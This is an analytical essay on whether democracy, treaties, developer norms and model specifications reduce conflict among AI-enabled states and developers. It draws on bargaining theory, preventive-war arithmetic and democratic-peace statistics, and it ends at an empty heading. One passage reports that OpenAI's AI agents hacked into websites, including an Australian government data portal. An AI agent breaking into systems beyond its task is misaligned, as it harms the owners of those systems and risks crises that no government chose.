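# Whether institutions and norms can keep AI-enabled states and developers from fighting each other

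## Who the actors are and what would count as evidence

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, sort intelligence and steer drones. A handful of companies build the most capable general models, known as frontier AI, and some governments rely on them. Scholars of international relations have long asked whether democracy, treaties or shared rules of conduct make states less likely to go to war with each other. The same question now arises for states whose power depends on AI, the companies that supply it, and AI systems that act for either. Do political systems, international agreements, company rules or written principles for AI models make these actors less likely to fight one another?

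Nobody can answer this question from the cases that matter most, wars between leading AI powers, because there have been none. The two leading powers, the United States and China, have not gone to war with each other since generative AI reached the general public in late 2022, but that period is too short to show that the risk is low. Even if the risk of such a war were one in twenty each year, four years would pass without one about 81 per cent of the time (0.95 to the fourth power). Longer periods of peace can also mislead. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, observe that no Cold War proxy war grew into a direct war between great powers, and they attribute this to crisis management that at times barely succeeded, rather than to low risk.

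States with military AI do fight, even when both sides have it. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, describes Ukraine, Gaza and the 2026 Iran war as testing grounds for the technology. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can recognise 64 categories of Russian equipment and strike after losing its radio link, and Russia's V2U drones pick out targets with no operator connected. But Russia, Ukraine and Iran are not frontier AI powers. Evidence about a war between two frontier powers has to be indirect, drawn from the record of past wars, treaties and company policies, from experiments on people, and from simulations in which AI systems play the opposing sides.

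### Actors and restraints

An AI-enabled actor may be a state whose military power or decisions depend on AI, a company that develops frontier AI, or an AI system acting for either. Companies have no armies, but they affect war through what they supply to armed forces, what they withhold, and what their systems do. An AI system could set off a crisis that no government chose. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online on their own) hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if the agents had entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would have assured the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

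Four things might restrain these actors, and they are easy to run together.

Regime type means a state's domestic political system, such as democracy or autocracy. Any effect it has on war must work through voters, legislatures, courts or the habits of politicians. Democracies rarely if ever fight one another, but they do fight autocracies, so researchers study joint democracy, in which both states in a pair are democracies. The United States and China are not such a pair, so even a conclusive result about joint democracy would have limited implications for them.

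A governance regime is a standing set of rules between states or companies, with or without enforcement. One example is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 states parties. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which would be a much weaker regime. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, in War on the Rocks, classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other but has no means of enforcement or verification.

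A developer norm is a rule about using or building AI that developers state and others expect them to follow, though they have no legal duty to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI published principles of this kind in July 2026, which exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. A norm can also become a legal duty if it is written into a contract. OpenAI says that its contracts with the US Defense Department exclude the same uses, which would bind both parties, whereas a company can drop a rule it has only announced.

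A model specification, sometimes called a constitution, is a document that sets out how a developer wants its AI model to behave. Developer norms mostly concern what customers may do with a model, whereas a specification concerns what the model should do when a customer asks. It works only as far as training has made the model follow it, and a buyer may want a model with fewer restraints. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon sought an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines a user's request. Such a model adds little restraint of its own, whatever its developer has promised elsewhere.

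Evidence that one of these restraints works does not show that the others do. For example, even if democracy prevents war between democracies, a published list of forbidden uses may not prevent conflict between any of the actors.

### How researchers measure conflict

The broadest measure in common use is the militarized dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers disputes from 1816 to 2014. A dispute may consist of a single threat or a long series of incidents. The project formally defines disputes as falling short of war, but in practice its coders treat war as the highest of five levels of hostility, above no militarized action, threat of force, display of force and use of force. Several clashes can together count as a war even if none would alone.

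Most researchers distinguish wars from lesser clashes by the number of deaths. Sarkees, in *The COW Typology of War*, traces the usual threshold to J. David Singer and Melvin Small, who began the Correlates of War Project and regarded the taking of life as the dominant characteristic of war. They defined war as sustained combat between organized armed forces with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths, and the project later specified that the deaths must occur within twelve months. Because the definition requires combat, massacres of disarmed people do not count. In a war between states, the 1,000 deaths are the total for all the states involved, and a state counts as a participant if it loses 100 people or has 1,000 armed personnel in active combat.

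The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), in Sweden, uses a lower threshold. Its researchers record an armed conflict when battle-related deaths reach 25 in a calendar year, and a war when they reach 1,000. They also require that the parties state incompatible positions over government or territory. The *UCDP Dyadic Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) illustrates how counting by calendar year can affect which conflicts are recorded. Thirty deaths between June and September put a pair of opponents on the list, but the same number between November and February may not if neither year reaches 25.

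These choices affect what a study can find. A naval show of force without casualties counts as a militarized dispute but does not appear in the Uppsala data. An intrusion by an AI agent that killed nobody would fall below every death threshold, and it would probably not count as a dispute either unless a state's military was behind it. Singer and Small originally counted only military deaths, so even a very large campaign fought by machines on both sides could fall short of 1,000 deaths. Ukraine has already captured an enemy position using only unmanned systems, according to Vision of Humanity.

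Most statistical studies of democracy and war examine pairs of states, called dyads, year by year. For each pair in each year, researchers record both states' regime types, whether the two fought, and other factors that might matter (trade, distance, alliances, nuclear weapons). *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a research brief from Stanford's Democracy Action Lab, explains that researchers study pairs because the theory concerns how democracies treat each other. The theory does not require democracies to be less belligerent overall.

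Datasets that count pairs of states are very large but contain very few wars. A world of 190 states has 17,955 pairs. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reported eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in any year since its series began in 1946. If each involved a single pair, fewer than one pair in 2,000 fought even that year. *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations* (King and Zeng 2001) argues that events this rare are hard to explain or predict, partly because researchers have collected huge numbers of observations with few and poorly measured explanatory variables.

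The Uppsala dyadic file contains only pairs that fought, many of them a government and a rebel group, so calculating the rate at which pairs of states fight requires adding the peaceful pairs from another source. A single dispute can also fill several rows. The Correlates of War Project counts roughly 300 disputes between 1993 and 2001 but more than 500 disputing pairs within them. Treating those rows as independent observations would overstate how much evidence there is.

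### How a real pattern can mislead

In this invented example, a researcher has data on 100 pairs of neighbouring states. Fifty pairs have settled borders and never fight, and 40 of these are democratic, meaning both states are democracies. The other 50 pairs have unsettled borders. Ten of these are democratic, and 2 of those 10 fight. Of the remaining 40 pairs, 8 fight.

| Borders | Democratic pairs | Other pairs |
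|---|---|---|
| Settled | 40 pairs, none fight | 10 pairs, none fight |
| Unsettled | 10 pairs, 2 fight (20%) | 40 pairs, 8 fight (20%) |
| All | 50 pairs, 2 fight (4%) | 50 pairs, 8 fight (16%) |

Among pairs with the same kind of border, democracy makes no difference to the risk of fighting. The bottom row alone would suggest that democracy cuts the risk to a quarter, but that gap arises only because democratic pairs more often have settled borders. Four-fifths of them do, so their overall rate is 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 20% = 4%. Only one-fifth of the other pairs do, so their rate is 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 20% = 16%.

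The border here is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so creates a misleading association. A country that fears no invasion may need neither a large army nor the kind of ruler who depends on one, and it also has less to fight about. Researchers can correct for this by comparing similar cases, as in the upper rows of the table, but only for confounders they have thought of and measured. The Democracy Action Lab gives trade as a possible real example. Countries with similar democratic systems may also trade a great deal, and such factors are so closely correlated with regime type that researchers struggle to hold them constant.

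Comparing only pairs of states with the same kind of border can hide an effect of democracy. Suppose the democracies settled their borders by negotiation because they were democracies, and afterwards had nothing left to fight over. Democracy would then have prevented war by settling the borders, but the table would look the same as if democracy had played no part. The percentages can't distinguish between these two accounts. Dates might, if they show whether the border agreements mostly came before or after the elections.

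In another hypothetical case, we have no information about borders, and peace came first. Neighbours that had gone a generation without fighting cut their armies and held elections, while neighbours that kept fighting left their generals in charge. The totals could again be 4 per cent and 16 per cent. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed outcome, peace, produces the supposed cause, democracy. Knowing the dates helps here too, but only partly, because a government that expects peace may open up its politics in advance.

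A selection effect is a difference that arises because the actors who adopt an institution were already unlike those who do not. Suppose the institution in the earlier example is a non-aggression pact instead of democracy. Fifty pairs of states have signed one, and 40 of these have settled borders. Signatories fight in 4 per cent of cases and non-signatories in 16 per cent, although the pact has changed nobody's behaviour. Most of the signatories signed because they had no quarrel to begin with. This is closely related to confounding, since settled borders still explain the difference, but a separate term is useful wherever actors choose their own restraints, as they do with treaties and company policies. For example, a developer that renounces autonomous weapons may never have meant to sell them.

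The example is also tidier than any real dataset. Even so, its row for unsettled borders has only ten democratic pairs, and one more fight among them would raise the rate from 20 to 30 per cent. Experiments avoid much of this trouble. If a coin toss decides which participants read that a rival country is a democracy, borders, trade and old quarrels cannot account for a systematic difference in their answers. But the participants are answering questions about a hypothetical war, and they risk nothing by choosing it.

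### Military AI at the end of 2026

In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the documents, which were released through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and all four contracts provide for a two-way exchange of information. These ties are closer than a sale of software would require.

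The department also runs GenAI.mil, a portal it plans to open to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's Claude is not on the portal because of a dispute over limits on military use. A federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon in that dispute in September, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

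Some of this technology already informs decisions to strike. The Maven Smart System, a Pentagon program that runs on Palantir's platform, analyses satellite images and radar, recommends targets and ranks courses of action before an officer decides. American forces carried out 900 strikes in the first twelve hours of the Iran war. Vision of Humanity attributes that pace to the use of AI in planning, which is plausible, though the number of strikes alone cannot establish it. China's armed forces have also sought to use AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

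Governments have agreed on little so far. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this. In the same month, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and any one country can block a decision under the convention's consensus rule.

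## Why AI-enabled states might fight, and what institutions could change

An institution can prevent a war only by changing something that would have led to it. Scholars who model war mathematically mostly treat it as failed bargaining, and much later work builds on the version in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). War harms both sides, so if leaders can foresee roughly how a war would end, they should prefer to settle on similar terms and avoid the harm. Fearon accepts that some leaders start wars because they are irrational, or because they enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. But he asks how war could break out even between states whose leaders think clearly and take all the losses into account.

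### Why a peaceful deal should exist

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. On average, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better than war for both. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width, 0.2, is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting.

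An imbalance of power shifts the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, but does not eliminate it. If A would win with probability 0.9, any split that gives A between 0.8 and 1 would be better for both sides than war. So a state's strength, or its expectation of gaining more than it lost, is not enough to explain why it went to war, because a weaker opponent that sees the same odds should concede accordingly.

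The argument assumes that leaders do not prefer an even chance of everything to a certain half. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the two sides do not need to divide the prize, which may be impossible for a throne or a holy city. The states could instead draw lots and give A the whole territory with probability 0.6. That is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, more than either expects from war. But whoever lost the draw could still fight, and Powell concludes that the real obstacle is the states' inability to bind themselves to the result.

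### Hidden strength and unreliable promises

States may still fight when one side has private information about its strength or resolve. Suppose B must make an offer without knowing whether A has a powerful new weapon. A would accept 0.5 without the weapon, as before, but with it A would win with probability 0.8 and refuse anything below 0.7. B can offer 0.7, which guarantees peace and leaves B with 0.3. Or it can offer 0.5, which leaves B with 0.5 if A has no weapon but leads to a war worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to B if A has one. If B thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A has the weapon, the lower offer is worth 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4 on average. This is more than 0.3, so B makes the lower offer and accepts a 25 per cent risk of war.

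A could announce that it has the weapon, but it would have the same reason to say so if it had none. Sometimes a state cannot prove its strength without losing some of its advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan's leaders knew better than Russia's how good the Japanese army had become. The Russians refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they did not believe that Japan would dare to attack. According to Fearon, Japan's word alone would not have convinced them, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

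AI may make this problem worse. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps points out that rivals can count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in data, proprietary code and private computing clusters. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and plan across many fields, because governments will be guessing at each other's abilities.

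Hidden information can explain only part of why states fight. If leaders often did not know how strong their opponents' militaries were, a rational leader facing an unexpectedly stubborn opponent should conclude that they are less likely to win than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, and suspected that misjudgement of a complex world might matter more. Powell adds that some wars began after the uncertainty was gone. As British leaders learned more about Hitler's aims during the 1930s, they became less willing to satisfy him.

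The other main reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one cannot trust the other to keep it. This can happen when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, but only 0.45 if B did, and that fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.10 of the prize. A would want at least 0.65 of the prize to hold back and B at least 0.45, which adds up to more than the whole. Both would still prefer some splits to war, but under any split at least one of them would do better by attacking. Fearon doubts that leaders have ever faced so extreme a case, even in July 1914. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve.

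### A preventive war in numbers

A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Suppose the prize is now worth 1 a year for two years. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.2 next year. Fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize for the rest of the two years.

Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the declining state. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the rising state will set the terms, and it will need to offer only 0.1, because the declining state could then expect just 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war.

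| Declining state's choice | This year | Next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | – | – | 1.3 |
| Wait without a guarantee | at most 1 | 0.1 | at most 1.1 |
| Wait with a guaranteed 0.35 next year | 1 | 0.35 | 1.35 |

The declining state attacks, although a guarantee of the whole prize this year and a share above 0.3 next year would have stopped it. The rising state would want to give that guarantee. If war also costs it 0.1, it expects only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from being attacked now, compared with 0.65 from the deal in the last row. But next year it could gain another 0.25 by breaking its word, and no court or police force above the two states exists to stop it.

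The declining state in this example fights because, as Fearon puts it, it fears the peace it will have to accept. This can happen even when nobody is mistaken about anything and the rising state plans no attack. Fearon sees some of this logic in 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, it would have had every reason to break that promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

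The result depends partly on who sets next year's terms. If the declining state makes the offers, as in Powell's version, it can keep 0.3 next year, because the rising state would accept 0.7 rather than fight. Waiting and fighting are then both worth 1.3 to the declining state. With a slightly larger shift in power, fighting becomes the better choice. If the declining state's chance of winning fell to 0.1 next year, waiting would be worth at most 1.2, even if that state made the offers. Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can get by force rises, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides would save by staying at peace. Here peace saves them 0.2. The rising state's value for war rises by exactly 0.2 in the original example, from 0.5 this year to 0.7 next year, and by 0.3 with the larger shift, from 0.5 to 0.8.

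An institution could therefore prevent this war in at least two ways. It could make the rising state lose more than 0.25 for breaking its promise of 0.35, or it could slow the shift in power. If the declining state's chance of winning next year stayed above 0.4, that state could insist on more than 0.3 without any promise. In Fearon's reading, European powers once did something similar by expecting a state that had gained territory to let its rivals gain some too.

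Making war more costly makes fighting now less attractive to the declining state, but it also reduces what that state can hold out for next year, which partly offsets the deterrent effect. If the rising state sets the terms, waiting becomes the better choice for the declining state only when its cost of war exceeds 0.4, four times the original figure.

Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war are exceedingly rare. Advanced AI matters to their theory because some governments may come to believe that it will produce such a shift.

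### How domestic institutions are supposed to help

In the examples so far, each state acts as a single decision-maker. Powell also shows how a ruling faction can start a war that its country would do better to avoid. Suppose that whoever is in power keeps 80 per cent of the country's share of a disputed prize and passes 20 per cent to the opposition. The rulers have an even chance of staying in power in peacetime, and a victory would raise it to 90 per cent. War would destroy a fifth of the prize. The country would win with probability 0.6, and a defeat would leave both factions with nothing. The country should therefore accept any share above 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Its rulers demand at least 0.71 or so, but the other state will concede no more than 0.68, so there is war. If the rulers had to divide the country's share 60 to 40, they would settle for about 0.56, which the other state would concede.

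Elections, courts and legislatures might restrain leaders in this way, by limiting what they gain from office. Bruce Russett, whose work the Democracy Action Lab summarises, argued that checks and balances and public debate also slow the decision to use force, which leaves more time for diplomacy. The main objection is that such constraints should make a democracy less likely to fight anyone, yet democracies do fight autocracies. A possible answer, from Benjamin Goldsmith and colleagues, is that an opposition can more easily attack a leader's case for war when the enemy is another democracy. But no domestic constraint of this kind would stop the preventive war in the table, because that war serves the interests of the declining state as a whole, and even a legislature that represented its people perfectly would vote for it.

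Another mechanism is audience costs, the penalties leaders face at home for backing down from a public threat. Fearon proposed in 1994 that these are larger in democracies, where voters can remove a leader. B learned nothing from A's claim to have a new weapon, because A risked nothing by making it. If A's president threatens war in public, and voters would punish a retreat, bluffing becomes risky and B has more reason to take the threat seriously. This depends on voters caring about consistency, but they may care more about how the crisis turns out. Leaders can also keep their threats vague, and generals or party rivals may punish autocrats who back down. If both sides have made clear public threats, the same penalties make it harder for either to retreat.

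Transparency should also help, because open budgets, a free press and public debate make it easier for rivals to judge a country's strength and intentions. But openness on one side can put that side at a disadvantage. Kreps expects that democracies may see value in publishing how capable their AI systems are, while authoritarian governments may prefer secrecy. Transparency also cannot solve a commitment problem. Both states in the preventive-war example already know every number, and better information could even lead a government to start such a war sooner by showing it how far it was about to fall behind.

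The last mechanism is habit. Russett argued that democracies carry their practice of settling disputes peacefully into their dealings with one another. John Owen argued that peace depends on whether citizens and elites see the other country as liberal. Christopher Layne tested such claims on four crises that brought democracies to the verge of war, including the Trent Affair between Britain and the United States in 1861. The Democracy Action Lab reports that he found leaders weighing security and power, and little sign in parliaments or public opinion of a norm against fighting a fellow democracy. Owen can answer that in some crises the two sides did not see each other as liberal. That may be true, but unless researchers establish what each side thought before the crisis began, defenders of the theory can use this answer to dismiss any counterexample.

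### Promises from a state with advanced AI

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this theory to a United States that develops AI better than humans at most intellectual work, well before its rivals do. Some writers expect such a lead to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get one's way indefinitely on everything that matters. Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible, but a rival government that expected the United States to gain such power and use it to end the rival's independence might attack while it still could. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make such an attack more or less likely. Patell and Guest propose restraint, a decision not to threaten rivals' survival even with the power to do so, though it would be difficult to convince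 rivals that the United States had made that decision.

The first obstacle they identify is the shift in power itself. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and a country's good behaviour among equals is weak evidence of how it would behave once it had none. The second obstacle is that intentions change. A new president may want different things, and so may the same president once domination is within reach. Elections add to this second problem. They are supposed to make democratic promises credible by letting voters punish a president who breaks one, but they also let voters elect a new president who never made the promise.

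A state can try to make its promise believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost, which differ in when the state bears them and whether they depend on its later conduct. A state bears sunk costs immediately, whatever happens afterwards. Installment costs come later but are also unavoidable, like the upkeep of a base in an ally's territory. In their model, neither kind shows that a state will be restrained. A state that secretly plans to dominate its rivals gains even more from avoiding an early war than an honest state does, so it will accept any cost that the honest state would.

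A state can make a more promising commitment by tying its hands, which means arranging to suffer a loss only if it breaks its word. In the model, this restrains an aggressive state only if the loss is at least as large as the gain from domination, just as the penalty in the two-year example had to exceed 0.25. The loss usually comes from damage to the state's reputation, and that damage may be far too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

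A state incurs reducible costs in advance and recovers them by keeping its promise. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, knowing that its hosts could seize or destroy them if it attacked a rival. This arrangement does not rely on anyone's disapproval. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough to deter an attack, and a country with overwhelming power might take them back by force.

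Laws about who may start a war could make breaking a promise more politically damaging, but AI may let leaders avoid these laws. Patell and Guest discuss a 2014 bill, never enacted, that would have required the president to consult Congress before a significant armed conflict. The bill defined such a conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. A first strike by autonomous systems might fall outside this definition because it could involve no soldiers and be over within hours.

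More ambitiously, the United States could make itself unable to dominate its rivals, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for domination or refuse to help with it (one proposal is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications), or weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. If rivals fully believed this guarantee, it would remove the commitment problem. But they would have to know that the systems they can see are harmless and that no secret ones exist, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Even a harmless-looking system could contribute to research that leads to new weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

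### Does uncertainty make restraint easier?

Patell and Guest calculate how much doubt about the United States' future intentions a rival could tolerate before starting a preventive war. Suppose that such a war would do the rival 10 units of harm, and losing its independence would do it 100. If the probability that a restrained United States later turns aggressive is *p*, the expected harm from waiting is 100*p*, so the rival waits as long as *p* is no more than 10/100, or 10 per cent. If losing its independence would do it 1,000 units of harm, a probability of just over 1 per cent is enough for war.

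The threshold depends equally on how much the rival would lose in the war. If it would lose 90 out of 100 by attacking a nuclear-armed United States, it would tolerate a risk of up to 90 per cent. The calculation also assumes that a preventive war would certainly remove the danger, which makes attacking look better than it probably would be.

Patell and Guest accept that reassurance would be very hard if a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. But they think real governments will be much less certain, so fairly modest measures might be enough. Their formal models do not cover this case, because the advantage always arrives in them, but the arithmetic is easy to extend. Suppose a rival sees a 30 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that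 the United States would then abuse it. The overall risk is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6 per cent. If the rival would go to war over any risk above 5 per cent, it attacks. Cutting the chance of abuse from 40 to 30 per cent lowers the overall risk to 4.5 per cent, and the rival waits.

So the argument can work only if modest measures reduce the chance of abuse, and in the paper's own model of tied hands they would not. That model has only two kinds of state, restrained and aggressive. A penalty smaller than the gain from domination does not stop the aggressive kind, and both kinds would accept it, so the rival learns nothing about which kind it faces. Partial measures help only if leaders vary in how ambitious they are, so that a moderate penalty deters a moderately tempted one. That seems realistic, but it is an extra assumption.

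The measures must also avoid making the danger look closer. Patell and Guest acknowledge that new rules for AI-derived weapons could give the impression that such weapons are coming. If reassurance cut the chance of abuse to 30 per cent but raised the perceived chance that a decisive advantage is possible to 40 per cent, the risk would return to 6 per cent.

Kreps, by contrast, argues that uncertainty is the main danger, because governments that cannot tell what a rival is doing assume the worst. The two views are partly compatible, since uncertainty reassures a government that would otherwise be sure of disaster but frightens one that would otherwise feel safe. Kreps's remedy is faster and more visible progress towards AGI. In the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage replies that racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Faster progress would also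 leave less time for reassurance, since a government that watches AI improve month by month may soon stop doubting that a decisive advantage is possible.

A deeper problem is that restraint, as Patell and Guest define it, covers only a rival's survival. The declining state in the two-year example expects to survive, but it attacks because peace would leave it with a tenth of the prize. A United States that kept its promise could still use its new strength to drive hard bargains over trade, territory or alliances. A promise of survival is enough only if war would be so damaging that lesser losses are not worth fighting over. That may well be true between nuclear powers, but then peace would depend largely on the damage war would do, not just on the promise. Where war would be less damaging, rivals would also need an assured share of the benefits of AI.

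Other proposals rely less on one country's promise. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends combining restraint on both sides with resilience, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict. In bargaining terms, a country that could absorb a rival's breakthrough would lose less power from it, and so would have less reason to attack beforehand.

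Agreement may also be easier where both sides fear the same thing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a series of games. Both economies would grow fastest if the two cooperated, but in the simplest game each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding decisive weapons, pre-emptive strikes or repeated play worsens the prospects for cooperation. Repetition often helps players cooperate, but Fearon had already explained that it may not when one betrayal could destroy a state, leaving it no later round in which to retaliate. The prospects improve only when Root adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control of AI, which could give them reason to cooperate on stopping the spread of AI.

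## What the statistics on democracy and war show

Democracies have fought each other less than other pairs of states have. This is what we would expect if voters, legislatures or habits of compromise restrain leaders when they face another democracy. Most scholars accept the pattern but disagree about its cause.

Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that war would disappear in a world of constitutional republics. The Democracy Action Lab credits the first statistical test to Dean Babst, who in 1964 examined 116 major wars fought between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. Michael Doyle revived interest in Kant's proposal in 1983 by arguing that liberal states had kept peace among themselves while continuing to fight others. In 1993 Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett used statistical models of pairs of states after 1945 and found that democratic pairs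 fought less even after accounting for wealth, alliances and shared borders.

The absence of wars between democracies is weaker evidence that democracies avoid fighting each other if there were few democracies. If both states were democracies in 2 per cent of the pairs that might have gone to war, and each of the 116 wars involved one pair drawn at random, the chance of finding no war between democracies would be about 10 per cent (0.98 to the power of 116). If the share were 5 per cent, the chance would be about 0.3 per cent. The count also depends on which countries qualify as democracies. The United States fought Britain in 1812 and Spain in 1898, but John Owen excludes both wars by arguing that the two sides did not see each other as liberal democracies, or were not truly liberal.

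There is much weaker evidence that democracies are less warlike towards all states, as Thomas Paine and Alexis de Tocqueville expected. Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali examined disputes from 1816 to 1976 in a 1989 study, which the Democracy Action Lab summarises. They found that individual democracies were no less likely than other states to start or join disputes, though they were less likely to escalate them. Pairs of democracies rarely went to war, but democracies did start conflicts with non-democracies. Periods with a higher share of democratic pairs had more conflicts overall but fewer wars. Maoz and Abdolali gave the credit to stable, clearly defined political systems, not to democracy.

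### Markets and alliances as rival explanations

Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that capitalism explains the peace between democracies. Much of the wealth in rich economies consists of skills, ideas and investments that an invader cannot easily seize, so there is less to gain from conquest. Open financial markets also give governments a way to show resolve without fighting, because a threat that frightens investors hurts the country that makes it. When Gartzke added measures of development, financial openness and shared interests to his models, whether both countries were democracies no longer seemed to matter.

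Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, traced this result to three choices in Gartzke's analysis. The sample left out observations from before 1966 and from certain communist countries. The models controlled for region, and they mishandled the passage of time. The regional controls are the most debatable of the three choices. If democracies cluster in peaceful regions, comparing pairs of countries only within a region may remove a false association, but it may also remove part of democracy's real effect.

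Michael Mousseau offers a different economic explanation. In some countries people routinely make contracts with strangers and rely on the state to enforce them, which might accustom them to impartial law at home and abroad. *Assessing the Capitalist Peace* describes Mousseau's 2009 finding that no two countries with such economies had a fatal conflict with each other in the modern era, and that democracy had no significant effect. The paper also records an early reply from Russett, who thought the effect of democracy might return if the models controlled for differences between regimes.

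Allan Dafoe, John Oneal and Russett answered a later version of Mousseau's argument in 2013. Mousseau had used spending on life insurance to measure how much an economy depended on contracts. According to *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, a summary of their paper, more than 90 per cent of the values for this central variable were imputed, meaning that they were estimated statistically because no observation existed. They also found a coding error in Mousseau's measure of conflict. After correcting these problems, they ran 144 versions of the model, all controlling for life insurance, and found strong support for the democratic peace. Oneal and Russett had defended that theory for years, but this does not make the imputation problem less serious.

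This argument would be hard to settle even with perfect data. Most countries with contract-based economies are democracies, so the two theories make the same prediction for most pairs of countries. Only pairs that have one feature without the other can distinguish the theories, and few such pairs exist.

Some evidence suggests that markets and democracy work together to reduce conflict. *Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito 2025) found that pairs of states with stronger trade ties had fewer militarized disputes, and that this link exists for pairs of democracies. If trade reduces conflict mainly between democracies, a model that treats markets and democracy as competing explanations will misestimate the effects of both. Trade alone has not been enough to reduce the number of disputes, which Ito notes has not fallen since the Second World War despite much deeper economic ties.

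In the 1990s, Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa proposed the Cold War as another confounder. They divided the record by period and found that before 1914, democratic pairs were not significantly less likely than other pairs to go to war. A clear difference appeared only after 1945, when most democracies shared an enemy in the Soviet Union and many were formal allies. On this view, democracies avoided war because they had common interests, which could change.

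Democracies may ally because they are democracies, so controlling for alliances, like controlling for borders, may hide some of democracy's effect. Longer records help a little. Gartzke and Alex Weisiger had argued that the democratic peace weakened as democracies became more common. Dafoe, Oneal and Russett corrected that analysis and found that pairs of democracies instead became more peaceful as the share of democracies grew after 1816. But that share grew most in the twentieth century, when American power and alliances also grew. The years since 1991 are a better test of the Cold War explanation because the Soviet Union no longer exists, although NATO still does.

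### Comparing each pair with its own past

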